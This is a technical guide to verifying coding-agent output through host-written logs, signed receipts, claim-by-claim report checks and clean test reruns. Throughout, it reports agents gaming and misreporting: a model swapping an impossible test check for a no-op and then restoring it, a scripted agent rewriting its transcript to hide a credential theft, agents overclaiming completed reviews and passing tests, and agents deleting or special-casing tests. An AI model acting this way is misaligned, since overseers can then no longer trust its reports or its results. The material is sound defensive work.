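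Datadog, a monitoring company, reports much better figures for a detector that reads the company's own pull requests. In *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe an early version that wrongly flagged over 10% of good changes. Six months of work on prompts, examples and exceptions for known safe patterns brought that below 0.03%. They also report a balanced accuracy of over 93.5%. This is the average of the shares of malicious and good changes classified correctly, so the detector caught at least 87% of the malicious changes in the test set. That set held only hundreds of changes, too few to measure a rate of 0.03%, so that figure probably comes from months of trial use on real pull requests.

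These results can't be compared directly with the benchmark's. Datadog's detector looks for deliberate attacks, such as code that steals a token, and these often leave more obvious traces than a missing ownership check. The company also sells the detector and tuned it on its own code.

*From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes Datadog's later system, in which a cheap model screens every change and a separate, stronger model investigates only those it flags. The stronger model can look up earlier commits, the author's history and the details of a dependency. On 690 test changes, adding it cut false alarms from 17 to none and raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86%, leaving one error. But the stronger model never sees an attack that the cheap model has cleared, so Datadog had to make the cheap model flag changes more readily.

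Datadog closed one of those gaps with a fixed rule. The cheap model tended to accept web addresses that resembled Datadog's own, so the company added a program that extracts every domain from a change and compares it with a list of likely imitations. The program passes any match to the model, so the model no longer has to spot the imitation by itself. A gate could also use a match to hold the patch for human review, whatever the model concludes.

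## Recording the run: execution logs and receipts

The checks so far examine what the agent handed over. A reviewer also needs a record of the run, because those checks don't show which commands the agent ran, whether the tests passed or which servers it contacted. The record's value depends mainly on who wrote it.

### Who writes the record

Many agents keep a transcript of the session on the machine where they work. An agent that can run shell commands there can usually edit the transcript too. The transcript may still be accurate, but a reviewer should trust it, and any test log the agent saved, no more than the agent's own report.

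*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) demonstrated the problem using scripted agents with no model. One script read a planted credential, tried to send it out and did not report it. A simple keyword checker caught this by reading the transcript in the sandbox. A second script did the same but then rewrote the transcript, and the checker found nothing wrong. The checker caught both scripts when it read a copy of the transcript that the harness had written outside the sandbox.

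Real models may rarely tamper with their transcripts. In 40 runs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 never touched its transcript, although so few runs can't rule out a rate of up to about 9%. But the outside log was useful even without tampering. In three other runs, on tasks with tests that no correct solution could pass, the same model replaced the impossible check with a line that does nothing, ran the tests and restored the check in its next call. The final files held no trace of the change, so a patch made from them would have looked clean.

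### What the host can observe

The host can watch a run from several places outside the sandbox, and each has a blind spot:

| Observation point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Each tool call, with its arguments, exit code and returned output | What a command did without printing it |
| File system, read from outside | The files that changed after each call and by the end of the run | Changes that a command made and undid before the next reading |
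| Network proxy | The servers contacted and the requests blocked | Traffic that bypasses the proxy, and usually the contents of encrypted traffic |
| Model gateway, a server that relays requests to the model's provider | The model's name, its instructions and its replies | Everything the commands did |

The host should combine several records of the run. Ghosh's harness logged every call and hashed the files after each call. It copied the project folder out only after the container had stopped, when the agent could no longer change it. The host also read the operating system's count of network packets. In one run, the only sign of a network attempt was a count of two packets, which probably came from a package manager checking for updates.

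Even when the harness writes the log, the output and exit code it records come from a program inside the sandbox. If the agent has replaced the test runner with a script that prints "12 passed", the harness will record "12 passed" whether or not 12 tests ran. The host therefore has to repeat the tests on a clean checkout, with a test runner that the agent never touched.

### What to put in a log event

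Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, define an event as a type, a time, a payload and a hash. The types include file writes, shell commands, tool results, commits and human approvals. For a shell command, a usable event needs:

- a sequence number, and the start and end times;
- the exact command, the folder it ran in and the user it ran as;
- the exit code, or a note that the command timed out;
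- a hash of the full output, with the output itself in a separate file;
- the files that changed during the call, each with its new hash;
- the network destinations contacted during the call;
- the hash of the previous event.

The harness should store the full output even if it shortens what it sends to the model, since the failing test may be in the part it cut.

An exit code of 0 means success by convention, but a shell line with several commands usually returns only the last one's code. Ghosh's own scoring program counted a failed test run as a pass because the agent had successfully printed a file afterwards on the same line. A gate should accept a test result only from a command that ran the tests and nothing else.

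### OpenAI's migration example as a test case

In OpenAI's migration example, the host writes the log, but the published loop records only each event's name, `tool_called` or `tool_output`. A run of ten commands would leave about twenty lines, and a reviewer couldn't tell from them which commands the agent ran or what they returned. The example also turns off OpenAI's hosted tracing by default, so a team can't count on that for a fuller record. The events themselves carry the calls and their outputs, so logging these as well would take only a small change.

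In the code shown in the walkthrough, the host takes the patch from the agent's final answer and does not compare the files itself. That answer must have a fixed type, `MigrationResult`, which is set in the agent's definition. The agent is instructed to "produce a diff, and return the structured migration result", and the host then writes the returned patch to disk. The walkthrough includes only the core of the function, so anyone adopting it should check the full helper file, `src/run_migration_agent.py`, for a comparison on the host.

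The agent's tests ran on the files in the sandbox, but the reviewer gets text that a model wrote about those files. The model may accidentally leave out a file or miscopy a line. If the host then hashes and signs that text, the receipt correctly identifies a patch that nobody has tested.

The host should instead stop the sandbox, copy the repository folder out and compute the patch itself, as it would for any exported folder. In OpenAI's loop, these steps have to come before the line that deletes the session. The host can keep the agent's patch for comparison, but the gate should use the host's.

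Three other values in the example are too imprecise for a receipt. The host copies a local folder into the sandbox, including any uncommitted edits, so the starting files may not match any commit. The container image is named `python:3.14-slim`, but its publisher can later point that name to a different image. The model name, `gpt-5.4`, may also refer to different versions over time. A receipt needs a clean base commit, the image's hash and the most specific model version the provider reports.

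### A short receipt

Suppose an agent has edited the rounding code in the shop program and run the tests once. The host could issue this receipt, in which the hashes are shortened and all values are invented:

```
{
  "base_commit":   "4e1f",
  "patch_sha256":  "b71d",
  "image_sha256":  "60ce",
  "model":         "example-model-2026-09-14",
  "commands": [
    {"run": "python -m pytest", "exit": 1, "output_sha256": "e402"}
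  ],
  "network":       [],
  "log_events":    3,
  "log_last_hash": "c83f",
  "finished":      "2026-11-18T14:07:31Z",
  "signer":        "gate-host-2"
}
```

SHA-256 is a common hash function. The exit code of 1 means at least one test failed. The receipt is still valid because it records the run correctly, so a gate has to check the results as well as the signature.

The empty list after `network` means that the proxy was monitoring traffic and recorded no connections. If the field were missing, a reviewer could not conclude that the agent had stayed offline. *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), a draft proposal for a common receipt format, states the rule as "absence is not a negative claim". A gate should reject a receipt that lacks a required field.

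The signature goes in a separate file or an outer wrapper, because it can't cover itself. When the host repeats the tests on a clean checkout, it can issue a second receipt for the same patch hash.

### How a hash chain and a signature expose a change

A hash shows whether a single file has changed. A hash chain does the same for a sequence of events by including each event's hash in the calculation of the next. Ng and colleagues write it as `h_i = H(e_i, h_(i-1))`, where `H` is the hash function, `e_i` is the current event and `h_(i-1)` is the previous event's hash. As printed, their definition includes the event's own hash in `e_i`, so an implementation has to leave that field out of the calculation.

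The log behind the example receipt has three events. Suppose someone later changes the exit code in event 2 from 1 to 0, so that the failed tests appear to have passed:

| Event | Hash in the original log | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent edits `src/prices.py` | `a1c4` | `a1c4` |
| 2. The agent runs the tests | `5e90` | `27d6` |
| 3. The host exports patch `b71d` | `c83f` | `f10b` |

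1. A checker recomputes the hash of event 2 and gets `27d6`, but the log still contains `5e90`. The change is visible.
2. The person who made the change replaces `5e90` with `27d6`. The checker now finds the mismatch at event 3, because its hash depended on `5e90`.
3. The person replaces that hash too. The log is now consistent from start to finish and ends in `f10b`.
4. The checker compares the end of the log with the receipt, which gives the last hash as `c83f`. The change is visible again.
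5. The person edits the receipt to match. The signature on the receipt no longer fits, and they can't make a new one without the signer's private key.

The host creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. The checker must get the public key from a trusted place, not from the bundle, or an attacker could supply a forged receipt and a matching public key.

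As step 3 shows, a hash chain on its own doesn't protect a log from someone who can rewrite the whole file. Hashing involves no secret, so that person can recompute the whole chain in moments. Ng and colleagues write that a hash chain makes forgery as hard as forging the verifier, but this is true only if the chain is signed or a copy of the last hash is kept where that person can't reach it. Ghosh tested a signed bundle by deleting four records and correcting the hashes in its list of contents, and the bundle failed verification.

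The signature has to cover everything a reviewer might rely on. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agent runs whose signed statement covers every file in the bundle, including the instructions for checking it. Its checker labels older bundles without that statement "signed content only". It also marks the time as untrusted unless the person checking supplies a certificate for an outside timestamp service, because a host can set its own clock to any date.

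Hashes and strict comparisons depend on exact characters, so if two programs write the same number as `12000` and `12000.0`, the hashes will differ. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, rejected 18 of 35 true messages over details such as number formats and file names in another encoding. The host should use one format for all receipts and hash the stored bytes, so that accurate receipts aren't rejected.

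### What a valid receipt proves

If the signature is valid and the patch's hash matches, the record belongs to this patch and hasn't changed since the host signed it. That rules out a swapped patch, an edited log and a test result copied from another run.

A receipt doesn't show that the tests were any good or that the code is safe. The shop program's suite might never check a price that needs rounding, and its receipt would still record a pass. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes a receipt system that rejected all 144 records with altered structure but accepted all 16 claims worded to mislead. The system was designed to check whether the record was intact, not whether the evidence supported the claim.

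A receipt may also lack the information needed to answer a particular question. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) examined 12 claims from evaluations of AI agents and found that generic signed receipts could not settle any of them, while a receipt that included transaction details settled six. A team should therefore choose the fields based on the questions its reviewers ask, such as whether the tests ran after the last edit.

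A signature also can't show that the signer was honest. Whoever controls the host can leave an event out before signing or sign an invented log. Ghosh concedes that his bundles don't prove that the keys stayed on the host, so an outsider has to trust him on that. A team reviewing its own agents can usually accept this, because it already trusts the host to run the gate. A customer or an auditor may need stronger evidence. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling payments between agents, gives the example of a bug fix where payment depends on a test run attested by secure hardware, or on equally strong evidence. Such hardware can sign a statement about which program it ran, but it can't improve the tests either.

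### Making evidence a condition of release

A receipt affects a decision only if the gate requires one. Ng and colleagues examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems and found that 11 recorded tool outputs and nine recorded file changes, but only two required evidence before accepting work as finished. These were GitHub's Copilot agent, which does so through pull requests and automated tests, and a benchmark. Ng and colleagues did the scoring themselves, and some products may do more than their documentation describes.

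One proposal is to record four linked pieces of evidence for a code patch: the change, tied by hash to the file before the edit; the command that started the developer's tests; its exit code and output; and a commit that connects the change to the result. A gate should also check that no file changed between the tests and the export, because tests that passed before the last edit ran on different code.

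The paper argues for this design but doesn't test it. A patch that copies customer records to another server may pass every test in the suite, so the paper claims too much when it says that an agent can't produce a valid test run for a patch that steals data. It is more convincing when it concedes that flaky tests, which pass or fail at random, will still lead a gate to wrong decisions.

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, adds rules about what each piece of evidence may establish. A test program can report that tests passed but not that a person approved the change, and a list of components can't show that the software meets its requirements. A passing result doesn't cancel a failing one for the same claim. This is a good reason to list every test run in a receipt, including the failed ones, and let the gate decide which still apply. Koch also has the applier recheck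 the patch, the policy and the approval just before the merge. He has published schemas and tests for these rules but hasn't shown that they work in live products or reduce defects.

*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that lets work advance to a stage such as "reviewed" or "ready to merge" only when there is fresh evidence tied to the current source code. In experiments with 18 kinds of tampering, the program never accepted a tampered receipt. The signing key was held locally, so this result probably doesn't extend to an attacker who controls that machine.

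They also compared versions of the program in 9,240 runs, mainly measuring how often the system carried forward work that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Among runs with an injected fault, this happened in 31 of 1,800 with a plain loop and in two with the gate. A version with nearly the same computing budget had 14 such failures, which they take as a sign that making review compulsory helps more than just adding a reviewer.

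The gate cut the rate from 1.7% to 0.1%, removing most of a problem that was already uncommon. The researchers tested their own system with one family of models. The runs came from only 24 tasks, so many were repeats of the same problem, and the result may not carry over to other code.

Strict evidence rules can also block good work. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave three systems 30 minutes for each of 20 real programming issues. An ordinary agent solved 14 of 20, and an agent with a separate reviewer solved 11 of the 19 that could be scored. The paper's system, which checks the identity of every task, patch and report before work can advance, solved 7 of 19, and none of those 19 runs reached its final stage. The researchers cut the study short after seeing early results, so they treat these figures as exploratory.

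Part of the overhead came from having language models prepare the exact requests the system required. Zhao and colleagues conclude that ordinary software should prepare those requests and leave the model to write code. For an export gate, that means the host should assemble the receipt after the agent exits. The agent then spends no time on the receipt, needs no instructions for it, and can't fill in a field wrongly.

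### What the software-provenance standards already supply

Software teams had to prove where their programs came from long before coding agents existed, and many of their tools can be reused. in-toto provides a format for signed statements about a step in producing software. Each statement identifies a file by its hash and contains a claim about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a claim about a build should contain, including the system that ran the build, its settings and its dependencies. Sigstore provides signing tools and a public log where anyone can look up a signature.

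A patch can be the subject of an in-toto statement like any other file, so a team doesn't need its own signature format. SLSA's third build level requires that the commands in a build have no access to the key used to sign the build's record. The same rule should apply to an agent's commands.

However, these standards mostly describe builds, where a person writes the steps in advance. An agent chooses its commands as it goes, so the configuration doesn't show what it did, and the host has to record each command during the run. Reviewers can also check some builds by repeating them and comparing the hashes, but repeating an agent's run will usually produce a different patch, even with the same model and task. The host can still rerun the tests on the original patch.

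An agent's record also needs details that a build record normally lacks. Koch's list includes the model and its provider, the instructions and skills the agent loaded, the versions of its tools, the documents it retrieved and the sandbox image. If a team later learns that one version of a tool had been feeding hostile text to its agents, it can search the receipts for every patch made with that version.

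Toraman's draft would let teams register agent receipts in a transparency log, a public or shared record that can show that a receipt existed and whether anyone has changed it since. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit, not an agreed standard. In the tests reported in *PCM*, log receipts caught evidence that was missing from the log but couldn't connect a claim to the records behind it. Teams with private code should also check what a public log would reveal, since even an entry without code can show who signed something and when.

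### Keeping secrets out of the record

A complete log can contain passwords, because it records every command and its output. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft, limits receipts to facts such as the tool's name, the decision and the time, and leaves out prompts and sensitive parameters. A receipt for a patch also needs the commands, which can contain access tokens. The host should replace every credential it knows about with a fixed marker before writing anything to disk.

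The host should remove passwords from the output before hashing it. If it removes them afterward, the stored text no longer matches the receipt, and the redaction looks like tampering. If a scanner finds a secret after the host has signed the receipt, the host should issue a new receipt that refers to the old one and explains the change.

Publishing a hash instead of the text usually hides the contents, but not if they are easy to guess. Someone who knows that an output contains only a six-digit code can hash all one million possible codes and find the match. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the host keeps that value with the restricted copy.

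A team can share receipts widely and restrict access to the logs. Ghosh published the hashes of his signed bundles but offers the run records only to reviewers who ask, because the records contain test questions whose licence he hadn't confirmed. Exports need the same care as storage, so NovaFabric refuses to export a recording that contains a symbolic link, because the link could bring in an unredacted private file.

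### How long to keep it

A receipt consists mostly of hashes, so it is much less useful once the hashed files are gone. In a note on execution receipts, Mindburn calls what remains "a signed pointer to missing context". In the example above, a reviewer without the output file could still see that the tests failed, but not which test failed or why.

Nobody can fill a gap in the execution record after the run. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) makes this point about messages between organisations, where stronger claims need evidence issued and preserved at the time. If the host didn't record the image's hash during the run, a hash guessed later from the image's name isn't evidence.

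Legal and contractual duties differ, so no single retention period suits every team. A sensible default is to keep the receipt and the public key needed to check it for as long as the code is in use, even after the host has moved to a new key. The team should keep the patch, the log and the test output for at least as long as it supports the release that contains the change. Build services often delete stored files after a set period, so the host should copy the bundle elsewhere before then.

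Refused patches need a shorter retention period, but the team shouldn't delete them immediately. Their receipts can show that an agent keeps trying to change the same protected file, or that several refusals began with one new tool. After revoking a credential found in a refused bundle, the team should delete the affected files and keep the receipt with a note of what it deleted.

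## Testing the agent's report against the evidence

A signed receipt can show that an agent's tests failed, but not whether the agent understood the task or why it changed a file. Reviewers depend on the agent's own report for that information. A gate should therefore compare the report with the patch, the host's log and a fresh run of the tests.

### What a report must contain

A report that consists of "Fixed the rounding bug, all tests pass" gives a reviewer very little to check. A checkable report contains:

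- the task as the agent understood it, next to the user's exact request;
- each file changed, with the reason;
- the commands run, with their exit codes and the matching log events;
- the checks that failed or that the agent skipped;
- the assumptions the agent made, such as that refunds round like sales;
- any questions that the user still has to answer.

NVIDIA's report template for coding agents in its NemoClaw sandbox covers most of this list. The agent has to copy the request word for word, give a reason for every file and paste in the test output. If it ran no tests, it has to write "tests not run because" and give the reason. The last section lists anything ambiguous that the agent decided by itself. In an export gate, the test output should come from the host's log rather than from the agent.

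*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), a study of GitHub pull requests, found that those rejected for poor design often didn't explain the design. It recommends a "confidence card" that includes the alternatives the agent considered and known edge cases.

The wording of each claim matters too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repaired a plugin and tested it with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. The researchers suggest reporting the mock test as it happened and adding that startup in the real program "remains to be checked".

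Fixed fields also keep an agent from avoiding false claims by leaving information out. If the report makes no claims, the reviewer has to work out everything from the patch.

### Checking a report claim by claim

To check a report, split it into statements that can each be true or false on their own. "I fixed the rounding and added tests" contains two. For each statement, decide what would show it, such as a line in the patch, an event in the host's log or a test result. Then look up that evidence and mark the claim:

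- *Supported* means the evidence shows the claim, for the same files, version and conditions.
- *Contradicted* means the evidence shows something else.
- *Unsupported* means the evidence doesn't settle the question. The claim may still be true.

A reviewer has to open the evidence, even if the agent has cited it. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) treats a citation as proof only that the cited record exists, and accepts a positive finding only if the harness can reproduce the observation behind it.

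An agent's claim to have "verified" something needs support from a check made after the work existed. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts running the tests, compiling the final files or inspecting the output as verification, but not a remark that the code "looks correct". A narrow check supports only claims about the property it tests.

Suppose an agent has corrected the rounding in the shop program. In the host's log, event 12 is a run of `tests/test_prices.py` that passed, and event 14 is another edit to `src/prices.py`. The agent's report makes six claims:

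| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "`src/prices.py` now uses decimal rounding." | The patch replaces `round(total, 2)` with a decimal function | Supported |
| 2. "Every price in the shop now rounds the same way." | `src/invoices.py`, which the patch doesn't touch, still calls `round()` | Contradicted |
| 3. "I added three tests." | The patch adds two | Contradicted |
| 4. "All tests pass." | Event 12 covered one test file, and event 14 changed the code afterwards | Unsupported |
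| 5. "I did not change any dependencies." | The host's list of changed files includes no manifest or lockfile | Supported |
| 6. "The fault came from floating-point arithmetic." | No event tests this explanation against another | Unsupported |

The second claim matters most, because a customer could see one total in the basket and another on the invoice. A reviewer who read only the patch would miss the problem, because the evidence is in a file the agent didn't change. Reviewers therefore need to search the whole repository to check claims with words such as "every" or "all".

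Miscounting the tests does less harm, and the agent only has to correct the number. Yang, He and colleagues found a similar mistake in a report that gave the number of pending tasks as 14 when there were 10.

The gate can settle the fourth claim by running the full suite on the final patch. If every test passes, the code is better than it appeared from the log, but the agent still had no basis for its claim.

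Claim 5 is about something that didn't happen, so only a complete record, such as the host's file list, can support it.

The sixth claim is plausible, because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly. But Python's `round` also rounds exact halves to the nearest even digit, so it turns 0.125 into 0.12 even though the computer stores 0.125 exactly. Either cause could explain the fault. The new code may be right even if the explanation is wrong, but a wrong explanation could mislead whoever fixes `src/invoices.py`.

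Yang, He and colleagues recommend that reviewers concentrate on claims that determine what people will merge, deploy or build on. A gate could return the patch if the evidence contradicts a claim about behaviour, run a check if the evidence doesn't support one, and ask only for a correction if the agent has made a harmless miscount.

### Using a model to check claims

A model can do much of the work of matching claims to evidence. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a program that draws a session as a graph that links each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. Ordinary software copies the events from the session transcript, and a model groups them and draws the links. The program keeps the copied events separate from the model's additions, so a reviewer who doubts a link can open the original event. Kim and colleagues demonstrate the program on two sessions but don't measure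 whether it makes reviewers more accurate.

There is better evidence on how well models find false claims. Yang, He and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and a list of common reporting errors, and tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. FaithDetector found 87% of the claims that the researchers had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct.

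Reviewers can accept a command's normal effects as support for a claim unless something in the record conflicts with them. In one case, an agent reported that `npm install` had created a lockfile. The log showed that the file didn't exist beforehand and that the command succeeded, but nobody had listed the folder afterwards. FaithDetector flagged the claim, but the researchers considered this a false alarm because npm normally creates that file.

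FaithDetector missed about one in eight unfaithful claims, so a gate can use a detector like it to decide which claims a person reviews first, but not to replace that review.

### How often reports are wrong

Published rates range from under 2% to over 80%, mainly because the studies count different things.

The lowest mismatch rate comes from Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They scored 23,247 pull requests by five agents on how well the description matched the change. One signal was whether a description that mentioned tests came with changes to test files. Only 406 descriptions (1.7%) matched badly, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Among 432 mismatched descriptions that the researchers sorted by hand, the most common fault (45.4%) was claiming a change that wasn't in the code.

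The 1.7% is probably too low, because the score found only 55% of the misaligned descriptions in a sample of 600 pull requests that people had also judged. The score also can't detect false claims about the code's behaviour, because it is computed without running the code.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the badly matched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The badly matched ones that were merged took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 for the rest. But Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 badly matched pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are roughly 62% for badly matched pull requests and 82% for the others. Some of the rejected pull requests may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and text such as "I'm starting to work on it". The gap remained after the researchers allowed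 for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but the study can't show that the descriptions caused the rejections.

The figure is much higher for whole reports. Yang, He and colleagues compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Fifty-seven reports contained three or more such claims. The sessions came from developers who chose to publish their logs, so the rate may differ in other sessions.

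They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what it had achieved, often after doing real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one in the pull request. Users needed a median of three more messages to sort out such a claim.

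In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for moments when developers corrected or objected to an agent. Of the 16,118 problems they found, 22.58% involved inaccurate reporting, not counting false claims that no developer noticed. The share grew over time even as problems in general became less common.

Agents can overstate how much they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to fit in each model's context window. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent had seen one distinctive line of it. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and didn't mention the unread files in another 27.5%.

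The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers chose demanding tasks, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce such false claims, so these rates don't apply to all work. But they give good reason to check a claim such as "I checked every caller" against the files the agent actually opened.

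The developers of these models acknowledge the problem in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's behaviour and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from subagents (helper agents it starts) without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the faults seen in coding work. A gate should therefore also log subagents' actions so that it can check the claims the main agent passes on.

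OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on training that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In later training, it set impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three newer models, all versions of GPT-5.6. In 93.6% of the runs where these models didn't finish the review, they still claimed it was complete or failed to disclose that it wasn't.

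Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the records contradicted nine of the builders' reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In four of the nine, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form, as in claim 4 above. The numbers are small, but they suggest that reviewers should check claims of success first.

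### Running the tests again

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports that one model submitted work in every trial, but an outside program found that it had solved only 44% of them. In Jarmak's design, an agent's own report can mark work as ready for checking, but only independent evidence can mark it as complete. For code, that evidence usually starts with the host running the tests itself.

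*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compares the cost of different agent tools, but its test procedure is a good model for a gate. Each run starts from the repository at the base commit, with a Python environment built for it. The agent's copy doesn't include the tests that decide the result.

After the agent exits, the harness restores any test files the deciding tests will change, deletes any files the agent created with the same names as new test files, and applies the deciding tests as a patch. It then uses the test runner to list the tests it can find. An empty list, a patch that won't apply, or a run that exceeds the time limit counts as a failure.

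Their harness tests the agent's own working copy, so other changed files or settings could still affect the result. A gate should use a clean checkout instead. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write code-analysis tools, records a hash of the submitted source and rebuilds the tool from it in a clean workspace with a fixed compiler version. For an exported patch, the host can proceed as follows:

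1. Check out the base commit on a disposable machine with no credentials, using a container image identified by its hash and the package versions in the lockfile.
2. Run the full suite on the untouched code and save the name and result of every test.
3. Apply the host's copy of the patch. If it doesn't apply, stop and refuse it.
4. Restore all test files and test settings from the base commit, remove any that the patch added, and run the original suite on the new code.
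5. Put the agent's test changes back and run the suite again.
6. In a second clean checkout, run the agent's new tests on the old code. A test for the reported fault should fail there.
7. Add any tests that the team kept from the agent, and run those on the patched code.

If the patch changes a dependency that a reviewer has approved, the host should install from the new lockfile after step 3. Starting from a clean checkout also reveals when the code depends on a file missing from the export.

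An original test may fail in step 4 for a good reason. For example, if the user asked for halves to round up, a test that expects 0.12 for 0.125 has to change. A person should compare each such change with the request. Running the original tests separately gives the reviewer a short list of these cases, so they don't have to search for them among the agent's other edits.

If a run never reaches the tests, the gate should record the result as unknown but still refuse the patch. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent whose edit to the web framework Django used a name without importing it. The edit was in a function that Django's test runner also calls, so neither of the two requested test suites started. The agent claimed a fix anyway. Recording a test failure would also have been misleading, because the tests never ran.

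Before a patch passes the gate, the host should require a result for every test it expected, not just an exit code of 0. The new code runs in the same process as the tests, so it could end that process early with a success code.

### How tests pass without the task being done

An agent can make a suite pass by changing the tests, the settings or the way the program handles the tested values. Most of these changes leave a sign in the patch or in the test results:

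| What changed | Sign in the patch | Sign in the results |
|---|---|---|
| A deleted test | A removed test function or file | A name from the first run is missing |
| A skipped test | A new `skip` or `xfail` marker | A test moves to "skipped" or "expected failure" |
| Fewer test cases | A shorter list of inputs | The runner finds fewer tests |
| A weaker check | A wider tolerance, or an exact value replaced by "is not empty" | None, because the counts stay the same |
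| A special case for one input | Program code that contains a value from a test, or that detects a test runner | None until someone tries another value |
| Changed test settings | A new filter or ignored folder, or `\|\| true` after the test command | Fewer tests, or exit code 0 despite failures |

Comparing the number of tests before and after a change can miss a deleted test. Suppose the shop program has 48 tests and one fails. If the agent deletes that test and adds an easy one, the new run still has 48 tests and all of them pass. Comparing the tests by name shows that one is missing and one is new.

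None of these signs proves that an agent cheated. Developers delete tests for features they have removed, and a wider tolerance may correct a test that was too strict. The gate should show the reviewer each sign with the agent's reason for the change.

A special case, such as a line in the shop program that returns 0.13 whenever the total is 0.125, is harder to spot. The original test would pass, and 0.375 would correctly round to 0.38, but only because the old code already rounded it that way. 0.625 would still wrongly round to 0.62. The host can test for this by trying many new amounts and comparing the results with amounts calculated separately from the rounding rule.

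Keeping the agent from writing the tests its code must pass prevents several of these problems. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) describe a research assistant that can try up to three times to repair code it has written. The tests come from the specification or a separate step, never from the same model, because the researchers expect that a model would weaken its own tests until its code passed.

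A wrong fix can pass even an unchanged official test. Gao studied a Django task about a wrapper around an output stream. Calling `flush()` on the wrapper, which should send any waiting text immediately, had no effect on the stream underneath. One model's patch flushed the stream after every write but left the wrapper's own `flush()` broken. The official test wrote some text, called `flush()`, wrote more text and then checked whether the stream had been flushed at any point, so the flushes triggered by the writes were enough for the patch to pass.

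When Gao cleared the record after the first write and then called `flush()`, the patch failed. It also crashed on output objects that support writing but not flushing, which had worked before the patch. The official test had failed on the old code and passed on the new, so step 6 wouldn't have caught the mistake. One patch for one fault can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates why a reviewer should ask which action made a test pass, especially when the test checks only that something happened at some point.

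### Labelling the strength of the evidence

"Checked" can mean that the tests ran the code or that a program looked only at its spelling and layout. Fischer and colleagues put one of three labels on all code that their assistant returns:

| Label | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Executed | The code ran without an error on the inputs used | Wrong results, and errors on other inputs |
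| Compiled | The compiler accepted the code, including its types | Errors that appear only when the code runs |
| Linted | The code has valid syntax and broke none of the style or error rules checked | Most errors in what the code does |

In their system, the harness chooses the check based on the programming language, so the model can't pick the easiest one. It runs Python, compiles C++ and only lints R. Without the label, a user might assume that the R code had run too.

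A gate needs to label each changed file separately, because one patch may contain Python that the tests ran and a deployment script that nobody has run. It also needs a fourth label, "not checked", for files that no tool examined. Even "executed" may be misleading if the tests ran one function in a file and the patch changed another. A coverage tool records which lines run during the tests, so it can show whether the changed lines were among them.

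The host should assign the labels from its own runs and store each with the patch's hash, so that a label, like an approval, is no longer valid if the patch changes. Jarmak also ties each result to the version of the checking program and the environment in which it ran.

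## Presenting the change to the reviewer

By this point the host has the patch, the results of the machine checks and its own test run, and a report with each claim marked. A person now has to decide whether to approve the change, usually from a single page. Trusted code must build that page from the exact bytes that the applier will use, never from the agent's summary. Otherwise the applier could make a different change from the one the reviewer approved.

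### Building the page from the stored patch

Chen and colleagues assume that whoever writes a pull request controls its title, its description and everything it adds to the repository, including comments, documentation and tests. They trust only the earlier version of the repository and the review system. A review page can follow the same rule and present the agent's commit title and list of changed files as claims to check, like the rest of its report.

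The host generates the file list and the diff by applying the stored patch to a clean checkout of the base commit. *Source*, the part of the SLSA standard that covers changes to source code, likewise requires a "clear representation of the result of accepting the proposed change". When the reviewer presses "approve", the page should send the decision with the patch hash it displayed, to tie the approval to what the reviewer saw.

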